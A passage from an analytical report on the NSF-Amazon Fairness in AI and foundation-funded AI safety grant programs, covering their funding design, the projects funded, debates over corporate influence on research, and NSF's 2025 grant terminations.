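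But the design doesn't help researchers who object to the source of the money, and it may make their position worse. Amazon's money came separately, so NSF could, at least in principle, have let a team refuse it. Once NSF has mixed private and public money, no team can refuse the private part, and SLES teams had to acknowledge the foundations' support. NSF could solve this by assigning the private money to particular awards and letting applicants opt out of those. If the foundations paid for a quarter of SLES, the other three-quarters was public, which was enough to fund many applicants who wanted only public money.

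Weber's proposal that Amazon give its share to NSF looks stronger in hindsight. Intel later paid that way, as the foundations did, so a company could do it. Amazon would have given up fairly little, because the code was going to be open source and the results public in any case, and the Apache license already includes permission to use contributors' patents that cover the code. Amazon's separate license mattered mainly for inventions that teams patented but did not release as software under such terms. Every winning university had to reach a second agreement to provide that license and some extra reports, and NSF had to defend the program against the suspicion that Amazon was buying something.

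Amazon might have refused to pay on those terms, but NSF could probably have managed without its money. Government Technology put the agency's budget at nearly $8.1 billion for the year. Amazon's full $10 million, spread over several years, was about an eighth of 1% of that. The government was proposing to cut the budget by more than $1 billion, which made outside money attractive, but NSF could still have moved a modest amount from elsewhere or run a smaller fairness program.

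### Larger partnerships

NSF has used company money differently in the National AI Research Institutes, which are large university centers rather than single projects. In 2021 it announced eleven new institutes at a combined cost of $220 million, with Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel among the funding partners. The companies supported particular institutes instead of paying part of every award. Amazon and Google, for example, backed one on AI assistance for older adults. If a company supports only one of the eleven, the other ten remain open to researchers who would refuse its money. The company can also pick a subject close to its business, and its interest in one institute may be stronger than in a whole program.

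In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and the chip maker NVIDIA $77 million to help Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute in Seattle, build open AI models for scientific research. NVIDIA's contribution was more than seven times Amazon's maximum for FAI and included its own computing systems and software. If the $77 million counts these at their selling price, the contribution cost NVIDIA less than it was worth to Ai2. Scientists who build on the models will also have good reason to keep using NVIDIA's chips. Ai2 got the computing power that universities and nonprofits find hardest to pay for, which FAI teams had no assurance of getting from Amazon.

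## What was funded and whether private money shaped it

NSF made 34 awards in the FAI program: 10 in 2020, 11 in 2021, and a final 13 announced in 2022. The 2020 figure comes from subtracting the 11 awards NSF listed for 2021 from the 21 that Amazon Science counted in the first two rounds.

According to NSF, some teams in the first round used game theory to study fairness or looked for the causes of unfair outcomes rather than just correlations. Others worked on racial disparities in health care and on getting food to people in need. The 2021 winners addressed hiring, child welfare, computer vision and legal documents that most people can't understand. By 2022 the subjects included seizures in hospital patients, refugee resettlement and crop maps.

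Five of the 13 projects in the last round dealt with technology that Amazon sells or uses: speech recognition, face recognition, machine translation, ad auctions and pricing, and predicting what online shoppers will buy. Six dealt mainly with health, education, farming or public services, and two with general methods. So Amazon's funding did not stop researchers from studying the company's lines of business.

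None of the 13 teams mentioned an Amazon product in its abstract, and neither did NSF in its one-line summaries of the 2021 projects. A team could still have tested one without announcing it beforehand. The project most likely to have done so is a 2021 project on crowd audits. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* explains that people in a crowd audit might install a browser extension that pools data on how an online system treated each of them. One person usually can't tell whether an ad or a recommendation was discriminatory, but a large group can compare what its members saw. The method would work on Amazon's site as well as on other companies' sites.

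### Theory, foster care and speech

Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania led one of the more theoretical projects. Researchers often treat fairness as a constraint. They look for the model *h* that makes the fewest errors, subject to a limit on how much its error rate may differ between groups A and B:

minimize error(*h*), subject to |error_A(*h*) − error_B(*h*)| ≤ ε

Lowering ε or adding a third group can only rule out models, so the lowest achievable error either stays the same or rises. In the abstract that Amazon Science published, Roth and Kearns objected that this approach sets groups against each other and makes it hard to agree on fair methods. They wanted to avoid the trade-off altogether. If a method reduces errors for a badly served group without increasing anyone else's, a company loses its strongest argument against using it.

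Another funded team asked the public which kind of fairness it prefers in bail decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes 30 mistakes per 100 defendants in each of two groups, so it is equally accurate for both. In each group, 50 people would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the algorithm wrongly jails 20 of those 50 in the first group and 10 in the second, the rates of needless jailing are 40% and 20%. Brookings reported that respondents slightly preferred equal rates of needless jailing to equal accuracy. COMPAS, a well-known risk-scoring algorithm, was about as accurate for Black defendants as for others but produced more false alarms about them. The survey can't settle which definition is right, but courts that buy such tools ought to know that the public may not share the vendor's definition.

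The foster-care project at the University at Buffalo had more practical aims. NSF's award abstract lists three: to help experts find hidden social biases in training data, to learn what foster youth and caseworkers each consider fair, and to develop a method for recommending services. NSF's public repository has five papers from the award. For two of them, the researchers interviewed care coordinators and clinicians at Hillside, a human services organization, to study how staff plan treatment, and mapped the goals, constraints and tools of their work. Staff typically have 30 days to assess a young person and write the first plan, with heavy caseloads and few resources. The researchers left the design of better tools to later work.

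The other three papers are further from foster care. One presents a framework for judging predictions of neighborhood change, which the team tested on home sales and foreclosures in Buffalo. Another presents a way to estimate whether a change to an online platform, such as a dating site, would reduce social inequality. The third proves that, in a simplified model of school choice, a school can gain by treating its current students in ways that hurt the school in the short run but skew later predictions in its favor. The gain grows as the predictions become more accurate and people trust them more, and the tactic increases inequality among students.

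None of the five abstracts reports a finished recommender. That is common in research, and it makes sense to learn how caseworkers decide before trying to automate part of their job. But according to its title, the project was for a fair recommender system, so anyone who knew only the title would probably assume that NSF and Amazon had paid for a working tool.

The speech recognition project came closest to Amazon's business. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois and his colleagues started from the principle that a speech recognizer works well only if it works well for everyone, including people with regional accents, second-language accents or severe disabilities. They planned "black-box" tests, which compare a system's results across groups without looking inside it, and "glass-box" tests, which identify the speech sounds in a dialect that cause its errors. They also planned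 new training methods to make a recognizer work equally well for every group in the data. The recordings would come from podcasts and the internet, and the team would assign speakers to a group only if they had said they belonged to it. All the software would be open source.

The team described the black-box tests as a way for developers to check their own products. Amazon could run them on its voice assistant, Alexa, and keep the results private. But outsiders, including the company's critics, could also run them without Amazon's help, since the tests require only recordings and the system's transcripts.

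### What the safety program funded

NSF funded 11 projects in the first SLES round, for a total of $10.9 million. In one, called CRASH, researchers at the University of Virginia set out to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that it does not fail the same way again. NSF had planned a second round of about the same size.

Most of the first projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only two are about AI that generates content. In one, a Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that generative systems would not stray from their intended behavior, in both the near and the long term. This is close to the work Open Philanthropy had long supported, but the program as a whole does not resemble the foundations' own AI safety grants. Their influence is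 easier to see in the solicitation, which emphasizes unintended objectives, than in the list of winners.

### What the partnerships added

Brookings estimated that FAI cost NSF about $3.3 million a year, less than half of 1% of the $868 million the agency requested for AI in 2021, which includes many uses of AI in other sciences. NSF's share of FAI is 2% or 3% of the $100 million to $150 million that Brookings roughly estimated for fundamental AI research. Amazon's contribution was small by NSF's standards, but it mattered more to a young field with few grants of its own.

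It is harder to say how much of the research would have happened without the partnership. Henry Kautz, the NSF division director, told Nextgov that the agency had funded work on fairness "for some time" before it began, and Brookings counts 21 exploratory NSF grants on AI and society from 2018 onward, so some FAI winners might have won other NSF grants. Kautz also said the response to the calls for proposals had grown, which suggests a dedicated program attracted people to the subject.

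The extra money did not last. Todd Leen, one of the program's directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" and would continue the work through its general computing programs. Brookings pointed out that fairness research would then likely lose its clear budget line and the joint reporting on its projects.

NSF had also promised contact with real systems. The projects had plenty of it, but mostly through partnerships with public services that the researchers could have arranged without Amazon. In *AI Needs to Learn How to Play Fair*, Leen said many teams were working with planners, health care workers, agriculture experts or the justice system. The Harvard fairness team planned to build its methods into a system that informs refugee resettlement, and the juvenile justice team at Bowling Green State University worked with real case data.

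There is less evidence of contact with Amazon's own systems. Brookings mentions that Amazon had added a fairness measure developed by Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford and her co-authors to one of its cloud services, where far more people could use it. This shows how a company can spread academic work, but Brookings does not connect the measure to FAI, so it may show that Amazon adopts useful research whether or not it has paid for it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists access to otherwise unavailable data as a major benefit of working with companies, but FAI teams were not guaranteed such access.

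The claim of open publication has the strongest support. Anyone can read the foster-care abstracts in NSF's repository, and one of the papers covers what online platforms could do about inequality, a subject that a technology company trying to avoid criticism would be unlikely to choose.

NSF had hoped to learn from FAI how to design better partnerships. To do so, it would need to compare FAI projects with fairness projects it funded alone, including what they published, who used the results, and how often they tested commercial systems. In its 2021 and 2022 announcements, NSF described the new winners' plans but made no such comparison and reported no findings from earlier rounds. Brookings asked some grantees about the selection process, and none had concerns. But people who win grants seldom complain about how the funder chose them, and researchers who objected to Amazon's money may never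 have applied. Brookings also disclosed that NSF and Amazon are among its donors.

### The case for influence

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, mentioned FAI while arguing that academics who want to study modern AI depend on a few companies, because recent progress in AI came mainly from data and computing power that those companies control. She compared this to the Cold War, when many American scientists depended on the military, which punished dissenters.

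Whittaker criticized fairness research more specifically in a passage circulated by Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris. She wrote that companies fund "their weakest critics" and promote "fairness fixits", which treat discrimination as a matter of bad code. In her view, this makes engineers the judges of bias and excludes scholars without computing training, who may understand the politics better.

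The juvenile justice project is a fair example of what she had in mind. Many American juvenile courts use scores that estimate whether a young person will offend again. The researchers planned to generate explanations of these scores, test whether the explanations helped young people and officials understand them, and check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups. One reason was that unclear scores can reduce people's "buy-in" to the recommended intervention. This work is useful if courts are going to score children, but the researchers took the scoring for granted.

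Other projects fit her account less well. The Harvard fairness team argued that the usual statistical measures can harm the groups they are supposed to protect, and it drew on economics to ask what fairness should mean. NSF also said that teams in the last round included social scientists, although its rules required the project leader to have computing expertise.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) had already compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies set up a research council that by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually controlled the funding, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical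 schools the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla included FAI among the technology industry's responses to bad publicity. They argued that money distorts research whether or not the funder intends it to, and did not claim that the companies did. Their argument doesn't describe FAI's project selection well, because Amazon never received the proposals and the money funded research on fairness, the subject that was embarrassing the industry. It applies better to publicity, since Amazon can cite the program as proof of responsibility whichever projects NSF picked.

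*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders mainly from the acknowledgments. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited by the study's measure, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This gap is weak evidence of bias, because companies may be good at picking strong researchers or may give them more computing power.

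The best recent evidence on choice of subject comes from a neighboring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had recently been funded by, worked with or been employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20% of the published papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie.

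Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the papers by subject. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The first subject tends to put the responsibility on users, and the second on the companies. The researchers did not settle on a cause. Companies may have changed what researchers study, or they may have supported people who already preferred subjects convenient to the companies.

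### Why these findings don't settle the case

Gnewuch and Ruas would count a paper that credited Amazon for an FAI grant as company-funded, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not look for ties to Amazon. Neither study separates grants by whether a public agency or a company chose the winners, which is the main difference between FAI and ordinary corporate funding. That difference should matter a great deal if companies usually exert influence by picking sympathetic researchers, but less if researchers adjust their own plans to suit the funder. Someone who hopes for an Amazon job or a second grant has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if Amazon never sees the proposal.

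*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as an interest that tends to make a person's judgment less reliable, whether or not they act on it. By this definition, an FAI researcher who tested Alexa would have had a conflict even if the work was impeccable. The paper also lists reasons for companies to work with universities, including public trust and access to future employees. Amazon could get both from FAI without affecting any results.

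The available descriptions of 24 projects, those from 2021 and 2022, mention no Amazon product. We can infer very little from this about whether Amazon's money shaped the research without knowing how often researchers name commercial products when no company is paying. If 3% of comparable NSF projects did so, the chance of finding none among 24 would be 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. If 20% did, the chance would be 0.8²⁴, or about one in 200. NSF has the award records needed to calculate the rate for its other fairness grants.

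### When NSF withdrew its support

In the one documented case of an FAI project losing its funding over its subject, NSF rather than Amazon ended the grant. Amazon's critics had worried that a company would suppress inconvenient research.

On April 18, 2025, NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) announced that the agency would no longer support research to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* confirmed that NSF had terminated at least 25 grants. One funded a project led by Shiri Dori-Hacohen that used AI to "detect and mitigate biased, harmful, and/or false health information". The leader and wording match those of BRIMI, a University of Connecticut project in the 2022 FAI round with $392,994 in NSF funding.

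UConn's *Announcing BRIMI* dates from March 2022, so the team had probably spent most of the money before NSF terminated the grant. The termination was still hard to defend on NSF's stated grounds. BRIMI's researchers planned to help patients, doctors and fact-checkers recognize bad health information, and Indicator found that none of the studies it reviewed appeared to work directly with a platform to remove content. Dori-Hacohen told Indicator that the termination conflicted with NSF's legal mission to improve Americans' lives.

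By May 21, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that nearly 200 of them belonged to Harvard. FAI and SLES each had a Harvard project, and the SLES one in particular may still have been running. NSF's list is a poor way to check the remaining awards. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks the cuts, found that it included more than 90 grants that had already ended. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, reported that the agency had not updated it since June 2025.

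Researchers could not appeal to NSF, but a federal court forced it to restore 114 awards in June 2025. Ross reported that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 and terminated another grant in May. Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent money in currently terminated grants at $762 million.

Fairness research is especially exposed to changes in NSF's priorities. Under the 2025 priorities, NSF does not favor projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. It still allows research on those characteristics when the question requires it, and a study of racial bias in an algorithm clearly does. But researchers now have to rely on officials to agree.

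NSF's priorities page, last updated in July 2025, lists AI first among the Administration priorities the agency will focus on, and NSF continues to invite companies and foundations to become partners. But its computing directorate, which also funds AI research, has been making far fewer awards. AAU, an association of research universities, counted 474 grants from the directorate so far in fiscal year 2026, 43% fewer than the average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. Spending may have fallen by less if the average grant has grown.

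The terminations also change the comparison between Amazon's separate payments and the foundations' pooled money. NSF pays out both the public and private shares of an SLES grant, so the team loses both when NSF ends the grant. An FAI team had its own agreement with Amazon, which could in principle continue after NSF stopped funding the team.
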